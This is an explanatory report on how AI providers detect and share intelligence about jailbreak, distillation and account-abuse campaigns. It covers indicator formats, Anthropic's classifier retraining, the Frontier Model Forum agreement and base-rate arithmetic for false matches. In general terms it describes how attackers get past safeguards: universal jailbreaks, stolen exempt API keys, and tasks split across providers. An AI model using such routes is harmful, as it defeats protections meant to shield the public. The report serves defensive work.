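# How AI providers share threat intelligence on jailbreak and abuse campaigns

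## What an attack campaign against an AI system is, and what can be shared about it

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, in a form that defenders can act on. Firms in banking, energy and software have exchanged it for years. AI providers have begun to do the same, because a group that attacks one provider can use the same tools against another. An AI provider here means any company that offers an AI model to users or developers, whether or not it trained the model.

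A provider trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or a biological weapon. It may also add safety classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests or outputs and can block them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that these safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks work for one narrow request, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it worth selling and reusing.

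### Jailbreaks and campaigns

An attack campaign is a series of connected attempts by one actor or group to misuse, manipulate or copy an AI system. A campaign may use a jailbreak, but some don't need one because the system wouldn't refuse any of the requests involved. Finding a jailbreak and posting it on a forum is not, by itself, a campaign.

The difference shows in how the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit through which six large AI companies share threat information, proposes to grade jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, its draft scheme covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores each from zero to three on four points: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. All four describe the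 method and leave out who used it, from how many accounts and at which companies, which a defender needs to know to recognise a campaign.

The main kinds of campaign are these:

- Jailbreak reuse: a group takes a jailbreak that works and runs it, with small changes, from many accounts or against many models.
- Access through stolen keys or fake accounts: attackers use credentials stolen from paying customers, or register accounts in bulk under false identities.
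- Misuse for crime or influence operations: a group uses the model as a work tool for fraud, hacking or covert propaganda.
- Adversarial distillation: a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model, at scale and against the terms of service.

These attacks overlap in practice, since a distillation campaign needs a great many accounts and a fraudster with a stolen key may also want a jailbreak. In each case, a single request often looks innocent. Distillation, for example, has legitimate uses. The Hindustan Times explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* that AI companies use the technique to make smaller versions of their own models, and let outside developers use it for products that do not compete with theirs. A question sent for an illicit purpose can be word for word the question a student would ask. Providers can recognize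 the campaign by the connection between thousands of such questions.

### What one provider can see

A provider can find many of those connections in its own records. Where the company's privacy rules allow, its investigators can examine prompts and outputs and look up the email address, phone number and payment details of the account behind them. Network logs add the internet address and the time. An investigator might notice that forty new customers pay with the same two cards and send the same long prompt with only the last line changed.

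No provider can see what those forty customers do at a competitor. A group that loses its accounts at one company can open new ones the next day at another, where the staff have no history on it. It could also split a job so that each provider receives only a harmless-looking part. When people run an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, on their own machines, there may be no provider with any logs.

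Ordinary cybersecurity has the same problem, and defenders usually address it by pooling observations. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that events that look unrelated inside one organisation can form a pattern once others add their data. Sharing, in a phrase the guide borrows, allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". The guide also warns that logs can reveal what a defender is able to detect, and that an attacker who learns this may change methods or pick an easier target. AI providers face a further difficulty because their most informative records are often their customers' own words.

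### Indicators and techniques

Defenders mostly share two kinds of information, indicators and techniques. An indicator is a specific trace that a defender can match, such as the internet address from which a group opens its accounts. A technique is a description of how the attacker works, such as opening accounts in batches and moving to the next batch whenever the provider bans one. The description still applies after the group changes its payment cards, email accounts and internet address, while the old address may no longer identify the group.

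Indicators expire sooner because attackers can replace them easily. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the Pyramid of Pain, a model that ranks traces by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's exact contents, are at the bottom. An attacker who recompiles the program or makes a trivial change to it gets a new hash, and the old one no longer matches. Internet addresses and domain names take somewhat more effort to replace. Above them are the marks an attack leaves on a network or machine, then the attacker's tools. Techniques are at the top because changing them may require a whole new plan of attack.

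The more durable traces, towards the top of the pyramid, are less precise and take far more work to identify, as Paine and colleagues note. A hash identifies one file, whereas "opens accounts in batches" also describes a university preparing for a new term. Knowledge at the top is also scarce. Paine and colleagues report that in January 2023 AlienVault, an open threat intelligence community, held about 5.4 million hashes of one common type but records of only 631 groups, each a combination of techniques.

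The exact text of a jailbreak prompt is much like a file hash, because changing one word makes an exact match fail. The idea behind the prompt is closer to a technique and may survive any amount of rewording. A provider that receives a jailbreak from outside can therefore search for the text and defend against the method. It also receives a working attack, which is one reason companies are reluctant to share jailbreaks freely.

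An indicator is of little use without context. If the sender adds which group it belongs to, what it was used for and when it was last active, the recipient can decide whether to log it, watch it or block it. An IP address that belonged to a fraud ring in March may belong to a hotel in June, and a provider that still blocks it will lock out the hotel's guests.

Little such knowledge about AI systems is public so far. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reviews the available sources and describes them as an incomplete foundation. One open database of AI vulnerabilities had 40 vulnerability entries and 10 reports. The concrete indicators the paper reproduces are mostly hashes of malicious model files, the repositories that hosted them and a few internet addresses. These help a company that downloads models from strangers, but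 do little to help a provider tell whether a new customer is a known attacker. The information needed for that is in providers' private logs.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Discussions of AI security often run together three activities that the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates. Information sharing is the voluntary, continuing exchange of safety and security knowledge. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that a defined event has happened, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the event and recovering from it. The Forum compares them on four points:

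| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between all parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
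| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

One event can call for response, sharing and reporting. Suppose a provider finds that a group has used a universal jailbreak from several hundred fake accounts. The provider responds by closing the accounts and repairing the safeguard. It shares intelligence by sending the prompt patterns and account traces to other providers. If the event meets a legal threshold, the provider must also report it to the authority. Sharing is the only step that directly helps another provider recognise the group, and the one a company can usually skip without breaking any rule.

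The Forum warns against making participation in a sharing group trigger a duty to report, arguing that companies would then limit what they share. The argument is plausible, but the Forum has an interest in the conclusion because its members are among the companies that would bear such duties. The Forum also recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings too slight for a formal report. These would often include the early signs of a campaign, such as a few odd accounts or a prompt that almost worked. The Forum itself has no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), held two days after the brief appeared.

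### How the exchange began

AI providers took most of their methods for sharing threat intelligence from cybersecurity. Firms in many sectors exchange indicators through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership bodies that commonly serve a single industry. Others buy or download feeds, which are regularly updated threat intelligence in standard formats that security software can read. A colour code called the Traffic Light Protocol shows how widely recipients may share the material, from without restriction to not at all beyond the original exchange. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection for some of the monitoring involved. CNA reported in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* that the act was due to expire in December 2026.

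Microsoft and OpenAI applied this practice to AI misuse in a joint disclosure on 14 February 2024. Microsoft's security staff were then tracking more than 300 threat actors, along with the servers and digital identities those actors used. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reports that the staff saw activity from infrastructure they already associated with known groups, and passed this information to OpenAI to help it look for misuse of its services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that OpenAI closed the accounts it identified, which belonged to five state-affiliated groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia.

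Many of the groups' requests were routine. They used OpenAI's models to translate technical papers, look for errors in code, research satellite communications and draft text that was probably for phishing emails. OpenAI concluded that the models gave them only limited, incremental help. A safety classifier that assessed each request separately would have had little basis for blocking most of them. Microsoft could link the activity to groups it already knew from other sources, a connection missing from the prompts.

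The case is a clear example of outside intelligence at work, but the conditions were favourable. Microsoft and OpenAI were partners with customers in common, and competitors might not do the same for each other. However, Microsoft promised on the same day to notify any other AI provider whose service it found a threat actor using, and to share the relevant data. Neither company said how many accounts were closed or whether OpenAI had already noticed any of them. They published mostly information about techniques, and did not publish the account details. Microsoft listed nine ways attackers use language models, for inclusion in the public catalogues of attacker behaviour kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

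Sharing between rival companies took longer to arrange. The Frontier Model Forum was given the job of building channels for it when it launched in July 2023, and began with briefings on work that members were publishing anyway. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says it helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreak vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found, and about OpenAI's threat reports. In March 2025 all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. About a year later, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged jailbreak repositories and details of security vulnerabilities. It gave no figures for how much they had shared, how quickly, or how it had affected attackers.

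Companies outside the Forum have fewer ways to share this information. In August 2026, more than 120 technology organisations proposed a wider exchange. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, said at the time that there was no broadly adopted framework for sharing information about AI operational failures confidentially, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

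### The kinds of evidence

Most of the exchange happens in private, so an outsider has to work from several sorts of public evidence, each with its own weakness:

- Company and industry documents set out what an arrangement allows, and seldom count what passes through it.
- Threat reports describe real campaigns, but the company picks which ones to publish; Microsoft called its five profiles a sample.
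- Two cases from 2026, one on distillation and one on a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Fable 5, can establish that something happened and cannot give a rate.
- Experiments measure how well a detector recognises known jailbreaks, on attacks that the researchers selected.
- Measurements of older sharing programmes concern ordinary cybersecurity, and may not carry over to prompts and AI accounts.
- Legal and policy analysis can establish what companies may share, which is a poor guide to what they do share.

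## How outside intelligence becomes a detection: technical and company documents

AI providers describe only parts of what they do with outside tips. The most detailed account comes from two documents that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in May 2025, when it released its first model under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Microsoft's product manuals cover network traces, and OpenAI's safety statements cover what happens to an account afterwards.

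Together, these documents suggest a sequence. A report reaches the provider, and staff check whether it is true and how much it matters. They turn it into a form a computer can apply, such as a rule, a similarity search or training examples for a safety classifier. The provider uses the result to check stored and incoming traffic. A match leads to a blocked answer, a closed account or an investigation.

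### Where the information comes from

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concerns people who seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic pays threat intelligence vendors to watch for universal jailbreaks in this field, black markets in jailbreaks, and leaked API keys, which identify a customer's software to the provider. It is particularly interested in keys from organisations that are exempt from the classifiers' blocking. Some vetted customers have this exemption because their legitimate work would otherwise be blocked, and a thief with one of their keys would not have to get past the classifiers.

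Anthropic also learns about prices by watching the markets. If a universal jailbreak sells for more than the company's bug bounty pays, whoever finds one has a reason to sell it. Anthropic planned to compare the two amounts and listed a higher reward as one possible response.

Vendors can also see what a provider's own monitoring may miss. Customers can reach Claude through other companies' clouds, where Anthropic's monitoring works somewhat differently. Vendors can see a jailbreak on a public forum wherever the model runs, so Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes threat intelligence and the bounty as independent of the environment. OpenAI is less specific about its sources. ITPro quotes the company on its "dedicated threat intelligence and insider-risk programs", which could mean vendors, partners or its own staff.

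Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists the warnings available to customers who build AI applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One alert fires when an internet address that Microsoft has seen used in attacks on other targets connects to the customer's AI service. Another fires on a suspicious user agent, the label a program gives when it contacts a server. Others fire on known phishing links and on connections through Tor, a network that hides a user's real address. The security company Palo Alto Networks describes a similar Tor alert for AI models on Amazon's and Google's clouds in *Suspicious AI model usage from a Tor exit node*.

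Much of this knowledge comes from ordinary cybersecurity. An IP address used to attack a bank last week may be used to send prompts to a chatbot today, and Microsoft can connect the two because it sees so much other traffic. Microsoft (2025) puts its threat intelligence at more than 100 trillion signals a day, though most of them may have nothing to do with AI.

Governments appear in the companies' accounts mainly as testers. Anthropic worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Government testers built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards. OpenAI describes a similar cycle in which the UK institute probed OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, the company strengthened them, and the institute tried again. Such tests give a provider early knowledge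 of a technique but don't identify an attacker, which a tip from a police force or an intelligence agency might do.

Providers also learn techniques through bug bounties. Anthropic wants its bounty to be the single central channel for reporting public jailbreaks, and uses participants' attacks to test whether its monitoring detects them. OpenAI also has a safety bounty, but it excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language.

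Firms that test models for several developers may carry knowledge from one developer to another. ActiveFence, a safety company, attacks models on behalf of their developers to find weaknesses. According to *SPIRE*, a marketing document from ActiveFence, the company adds its findings to a database of known attacks that its commercial detection product uses. A weakness found at one developer could then help protect another company's system without the two companies exchanging anything.

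Other AI providers are the least visible source in these documents. Microsoft helped OpenAI in this way in 2024. Anthropic's safeguards report was published two months after the Frontier Model Forum's members signed their sharing agreement, but it mentions the Forum as the organiser of a workshop on threats. Anthropic says it learns about new jailbreaks from its bounty, its own monitoring, threat intelligence from contracted vendors, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards). Other providers may have contributed through another channel, but the public version doesn't show whether they did.

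### The formats

A tip can be a plain email, but a provider that receives thousands of indicators a week needs a format that software can read. Many security teams use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). A STIX file, called a bundle, contains objects such as an indicator, a malware file or a threat actor, along with the relationships between them, so an indicator arrives with its context.

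An indicator in STIX usually includes a pattern for software to match. This works well for addresses and file hashes, which either match or don't. Dogesec, which makes threat intelligence software, explains in a technical guide that it works badly for prompts because attackers can easily reword them. A prompt's danger also depends on the system that receives it. For example, a request to list customer records is harmless if the chatbot has no access to any.

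NOVA, an open-source tool, uses more flexible rules. According to its description, a rule can test a prompt for keywords, test it for similarity of meaning, or have a language model answer a question about it. Whoever writes a rule decides how to combine these tests. For example, a rule against requests for remote-control malware might match prompts that contain a certain networking term and either closely resemble a written description of such a request or get a "yes" from the language model. Nova Hunting, the project behind the tool, keeps a public collection of rules that defenders can reuse.

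Dogesec argues that such rules still work after an attacker rewords a prompt. In the guide's simplified example, this holds only if the new wording keeps one required word. A prompt without that word would escape even if it matched the rule's other tests. Dropping the keyword would close that gap, but a language model would then have to examine far more prompts. A provider with heavy traffic may prefer to keep the keyword as a first test and accept some misses.

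NOVA's creator, Thomas Roccia, also developed PromptIntel, a database of hostile prompts, and coined the term "indicators of prompt compromise" for the signs these prompts contain. According to Anvilogic, a security vendor, the indicators include attempts to manipulate the model and harmful uses of its ordinary functions, such as writing malicious code. Indicators of harmful use are relevant to campaigns that don't need a jailbreak.

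The dogesec guide shows how to convert a PromptIntel record into STIX. It defines a new object type for the prompt text and puts the NOVA rule inside the indicator. Other objects identify the author, any related malware files and any known attacker. A recipient can then read the evidence and run the rule if its software supports the new object type and NOVA rules in indicators.

The guide's sample record illustrates that a good format does not make up for weak information. It links one prompt to six malware hashes but lists the threat actor as an anonymous researcher. It also lists the severity as medium, while the rule inside it lists high. The conversion fills STIX's confidence field with the average rating from PromptIntel's users. Nobody had rated this record, so it would arrive with a confidence of zero. A provider would have to investigate the prompt before acting on it.

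MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, organised by the attacker's aim (a tactic) and the means of achieving it (a technique). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in early 2026, up from 66 techniques the previous October. One technique is jailbreaking a language model. A common label lets two companies confirm that they are discussing the same kind of attack. They can't use the label to identify an account in a log, because it covers every jailbreak, from one person's joke to an organised group's main tool.

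*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes how MITRE put the ATLAS catalogue into STIX so that security software can read it alongside MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. It also describes the AI Incident Sharing initiative, which MITRE opened in September 2024 and built on the same format. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident, and a community of trusted contributors receives anonymised data. IT Brew (2024) reported that MITRE kept the number of required fields low to make submission easier, and that it removes identifying details so that companies need not fear for their reputations.

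Both choices probably attract more reports, but they could also make each report less useful for detection. A provider looking for a campaign needs the dates, addresses and account details that a cautious company would leave out. Colter and colleagues list information about the attacker among the things worth sharing, but do not specify how much of it remains after anonymisation.

Most participants in the MITRE projects that developed the scheme were security vendors or potential victims, including banks, telecoms companies and a hospital group. Microsoft was the only large AI provider named. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), the MITRE centre that runs these projects, planned to speed up incident sharing the following year. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS had moved to monthly updates by spring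 2026. The programme had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It had also helped produce a first "Rapid Response Report", intended to get an analysis of a major AI incident to defenders sooner.

### Checking a report

Before building a detection, the provider has to check whether the report is correct. A leaked key is the easiest case because the provider issued it and can look up the owner and cancel it. For an internet address, staff need to know when the report's sender last saw the attacker use it and who else uses it. Staff have to try a jailbreak on the provider's own models, because one that works elsewhere may fail on them, or may get past the safeguards but produce a useless answer.

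In its safeguards report, Anthropic says most of the jailbreaks found in testing reduce the quality of the model's answers, often severely. Its response to a jailbreak therefore depends on how much of the model's ability survives and how many different requests the jailbreak works for. Anthropic also considers whether the jailbreak is widely known, what resources a fix would require and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

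Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for cyberattacks that scores jailbreaks on the same four points as the Frontier Model Forum's scale. The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer, it is rated 0 without further scoring. Otherwise, staff may raise the calculated level but never lower it, for example if no quick repair exists or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

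Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same result today scores 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall without any change to the model, so a provider that receives an old report needs to assess it again.

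### Rules, similarity searches and classifiers

Exact matching is the simplest method. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists blocklists and hash-matching among the company's monitoring tools, alongside classifiers and reasoning models. Blocklists and hash-matching are fast and inexpensive to run, and staff can easily explain why a match occurred. They suit addresses, files and account details.

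A similarity search looks for near matches. A common approach for text is to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The system compares a new prompt's embedding with those of known attacks and flags the prompt if the distance to any of them is below a set limit. A higher limit catches more reworded attacks but also flags more innocent prompts, such as a question about how a famous jailbreak worked, which may use much the same language as an attempt to use it.

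Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and their co-authors consider how to do this for other parts of an AI system. Besides file hashes and internet addresses, they propose suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in datasets and altered training scripts as indicators. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. An attacker who plants a hidden behaviour in a model can alter a few weights before uploading it again, which changes the file's hash but almost nothing else.

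Deep hashing, one of the methods they review, addresses this problem. Software first extracts features such as the model's weights, its structure or the way it splits up text. It then turns these into a short string of ones and zeros, so that similar models get similar strings. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. If a known malicious model has the string 10110100, a model with the string 10110110 differs in only one position, which would suggest that it is a close relative.

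Malware analysts already use related methods, such as fuzzy hashing, which looks for partial matches between files. TLSH and LZJD produce a short summary of a file that software can compare with other summaries. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest starting with an exact lookup, then running similarity searches and combining the scores from several methods. Their paper is a literature review, so they have not tried this on AI systems, and they leave the design and testing of such indicators to future work.

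The review also found problems in the reference material that defenders would use for comparison. The AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but contributors often left out optional fields such as the attacker's intent and the type of failure. Collections of hostile prompts varied widely in quality. One of the largest had about 602,000 samples but covered a narrow range of attacks and had no labels to separate them from harmless text. Krawczyk and colleagues advise against using it, relying on an evaluation by the security company HiddenLayer. A detector built on such data could learn to recognize the attacks typical of one hacking competition but miss the ones criminals use.

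The third option is to retrain a safety classifier. A single reported jailbreak gives a classifier little to learn from, so Anthropic has a language model write many variations of it, a method the company calls jailbreak proliferation. Training on these variations teaches the classifier to block similar requests.

Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise. It divided them by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

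The improved system also wrongly blocked more of one set of difficult but legitimate biology questions, 21.5% compared with 17.9% before. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless biology would correct this. The test also favoured the method somewhat, because both halves came from the same exercise and the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether such training works against a truly new kind of jailbreak.

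### Past traffic, live traffic and the response

The new detector can run on live traffic or past conversations. A live classifier has to judge each request quickly and with little compute, since the user is waiting. Offline monitoring of past conversations can use slower, more capable models. Anthropic uses it to find jailbreaks that got past the live classifiers and to estimate how often this happens. By then the user already has the answer, but Anthropic can still find the account and improve its safeguards.

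Searching past traffic can show whether a newly reported campaign was already active at the provider. The search can only cover the data the provider has kept, and Anthropic notes that retention and privacy rules limit its monitoring. If a provider deletes its logs after a month, a search for activity from three months ago would find nothing, even if the group was active every day at the time. Slow sharing therefore gives attackers more time to change their methods and makes it more likely that providers have already deleted the evidence.

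Another gap arises when the attacker uses a different company's application built on the provider's model. The provider's logs show requests from the application, but the person behind them may be any one of thousands of users. Microsoft lets developers attach the end user's identity or internet address to each request, so an investigator can block that user or connect several alerts to the same person. Without this information, the provider may have to choose between suspending a legitimate business and leaving the attacker alone.

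Microsoft's alerts also show that a detected jailbreak attempt isn't always blocked. One alert covers attempts that Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, blocked, and another covers attempts that the filter detected but let through, either because of the customer's settings or because the detection was low-confidence. Microsoft rates both as medium severity. It rates connections from suspicious addresses or from Tor as high severity, although it acknowledges that people use Tor for legitimate reasons. The alerts go to the customer's security team, which has to decide what they mean.

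OpenAI sends flagged accounts and conversations to trained reviewers, who assess them in context. According to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of OpenAI's statement, the company may disable the account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. To recognize a banned user, OpenAI has to keep some record of the traces they leave. Other providers could use indicators drawn from those records.

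A provider can also take milder measures than closing an account. For its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI treats accounts it assesses as higher risk more conservatively, and it has trained the model to adjust its behaviour for these users. This suits uncertain outside information, because the model might refuse some cybersecurity questions from a customer who matches a suspicious address, which is much less serious than losing the account.

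If the safeguard itself needs repair, Anthropic expects it can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, but fixing a more fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. The company predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each one lasted five days between publication and repair, new ones could appear no more often than every 25 to 50 days for the prediction to hold. The forecast covered safeguards that had only just come into use, and it assumed that Anthropic would hear of public jailbreaks soon after they appeared.

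### An invented example of false matches

An invented example shows why a correct indicator can still be a poor reason for a ban. A provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a campaign. Another company shares an indicator, such as a range of internet addresses, that matches 60% of the campaign's accounts and only 0.01% of the other accounts.

The matches include 600 of the campaign's 1,000 accounts. Only 0.01% of the other 9,999,000 accounts match, but that is still about 1,000 accounts. A matched account therefore has a 37.5% chance of belonging to the campaign. If the provider banned every match, it would shut out about five innocent customers for every three attackers and leave 400 of the attackers' accounts open.

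Now the provider also requires a second indicator, such as a payment detail, that matches half of the campaign's accounts and 1% of the others. If the two indicators are independent, 300 of the 600 campaign accounts match both, and so do about 10 of the 1,000 innocent ones, so almost 97% of the matches are correct. The second indicator is much less precise than the first, but it works well because it is applied to a group where attackers are already common.

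The same calculation is easier to follow as odds. At the start there is one campaign account for about every 10,000 others. The first indicator is 6,000 times as likely to match a campaign account as an innocent one (60% divided by 0.01%), which raises the odds to 0.6 to 1. The second is 50 times as likely, which raises the odds to 30 to 1.

Multiplying this way is valid only if the indicators are independent within each group, so that an innocent customer who matches the first is no more likely than any other innocent customer to match the second. In practice, the indicators may be closely related. Suppose the address range belongs to a commercial VPN, which hides users' locations, and the second indicator is a payment card from a different country than the internet address. Many innocent VPN users will match both, and if half do, the second indicator removes only 500 of the 1,000 false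 matches.

| Requirement | Campaign accounts matched | Other accounts matched | Matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First indicator only | 600 | about 1,000 | 37.5% |
| Both indicators, independent | 300 | about 10 | about 97% |
| Both indicators, with half of the falsely matched accounts also matching the second | 300 | about 500 | 37.5% |

In the last row, the second check's only effect is to let half of the detected attackers go. Two threat feeds that copied the same original report would cause a similar problem, since their agreement would add no new evidence. With the percentages given here, the number of campaign accounts that match both indicators could also range from 100, if the group used different traces for different accounts, to 500, if the same accounts carried both.

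The result also depends on the recipient. If the group never attacked this provider, the first indicator would still match about 1,000 accounts, all of them innocent. A company with only one million accounts, 1,000 of them in the campaign, would get about 100 false matches, and 86% of its matches would be correct. A company that shares an indicator therefore cannot tell others how reliable it will be for them, even after careful measurement on its own customers.

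So a single shared indicator is usually a reason to look more closely at an account, or to apply a mild and reversible restriction. A ban needs more evidence, preferably from the provider's own records, such as similar prompts or accounts opened within minutes of each other. But when the indicator is a stolen key that the provider can identify with certainty, it makes sense to cancel the key immediately.

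### What companies do not publish

Companies rarely publish how many detections began with outside information, so real versions of these figures are hard to find. Anthropic's safeguards report attributes a small number of potentially effective jailbreak discoveries to its bounty and other red-teaming, but none to its vendors. This is weak evidence against the vendors, since the report appeared as the safeguards were coming into use. Microsoft's manual explains what triggers each alert, but not how often an alert fires or is right. Cunningham and Dotter count ATLAS's new techniques and case studies, but don't say how many incidents companies have shared.

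The documents therefore show that some providers have arranged to receive outside intelligence and have ways to use it. They cannot show whether it helps providers catch many campaigns they would otherwise have missed. To find out, a company would have to record what first drew its attention to each campaign and how long the tip took to arrive, and check whether its own systems had already flagged the accounts. Even then the answer might be unclear, since an investigator may ignore a weak internal alert for weeks and act on it only when an outside tip explains it.

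## What the Frontier Model Forum agreement covers

The main formal arrangement for sharing information between rival AI companies is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced on 28 March 2025. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement is voluntary, so a member that finds a serious jailbreak may send it to the other five or keep it to itself. The Forum spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what members could exchange and what legal protection they would need. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), written testimony to a US House subcommittee, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, calls the result a "side agreement" and confirms that all six members are party to it. The Forum's *Publications* page does not list the agreement, so outsiders have to rely on the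 Forum's summaries.

### The three categories

The agreement lets members share three categories of information, all concerning frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and risks to national security and public safety. The Forum's main examples of these risks are advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

"Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws" are faults that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The Frontier Model Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (crafted to make a model fail), data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from) and other ways to bypass safeguards. Members may exchange related "artifacts", according to the Forum's progress update of February 2026. These presumably include the prompts themselves, which a recipient could try on its own model the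 same day.

"Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members may share information about possible attackers, their routes of attack and cyber-threat indicators. This category is the most useful for recognising a campaign because it covers the attackers themselves.

"Capabilities of concern" are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. Information about these capabilities can also help a provider find attackers. If a company learns that a rival's model can now perform a difficult step in a cyberattack, it may want to check whether its own customers have started asking for that step.

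A serious campaign could involve all three kinds of information. Suppose a group uses stolen accounts and a universal jailbreak to get help with an attack on a power grid. The jailbreak is a vulnerability, the stolen account keys and the group's internet addresses are threat information, and the model's ability to help with the attack is a capability of concern.

Other campaigns fit the agreement poorly. A propaganda group that pays for its own account and requests only text the model does not refuse to write has not bypassed a safeguard. Breaking the terms of service arguably makes its access unauthorised, but a few hundred fake comments would rarely pose a large-scale risk to public safety. Much ordinary fraud raises the same difficulty. Companies can still warn each other about such groups directly, as Microsoft promised to do in 2024. The Forum's summaries do not explain how it treats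 these cases.

### The nine permitted uses

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection, develop indicators of compromise and profile attackers |
| Safe development of models | Guide safety-specific development, for example with synthetic training data that addresses a known safety gap |
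| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and red-teaming exercises that identify or reduce safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Improve defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Advance research on responsible development and enable independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies, governance and compliance on safety and security |
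| Monitoring and detection systems | Improve systems that detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in the organisation's own systems |

These uses cover most of what a company must do to detect misuse from a tip. The list does not mention closing accounts, but a company allowed to use the information to detect misuse can presumably act on what it finds.

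Every permitted use on the list relates to safety or security. The Forum gives no examples of forbidden uses, but it seems clear that a recipient could not use a rival's data to improve its own model's general coding ability, tell customers in a sales pitch that the rival's safeguards had failed, or search account traces for the names of the rival's large customers.

Information about capabilities is harder to confine. If a company learns that a competitor's unreleased model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, it is allowed to use that information to update its safety tests but not to bring forward its own product launch. An executive who knows about the capability will find it hard to ignore when setting the launch date. Companies could reduce this risk by restricting the information to safety and security staff. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property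 and keep the exchange within antitrust law, but it does not explain in its summaries who checks how recipients use the material or what happens if a recipient breaks the rules.

Adversarial distillation is another hard case because preventing it protects both a company's safeguards and its profits. Meserole told the House hearing that antitrust concerns have limited the members to discussing how to identify it, not how to counter it (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

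### Reported results

In its February 2026 update, the Forum said that members had shared the information covered by the agreement, and that the jailbreak repositories, vulnerability details and improved safety protocols they shared had supported their efforts to make their models safer. By May, the Forum was making the stronger claim that the shared information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document describes any of these improvements.

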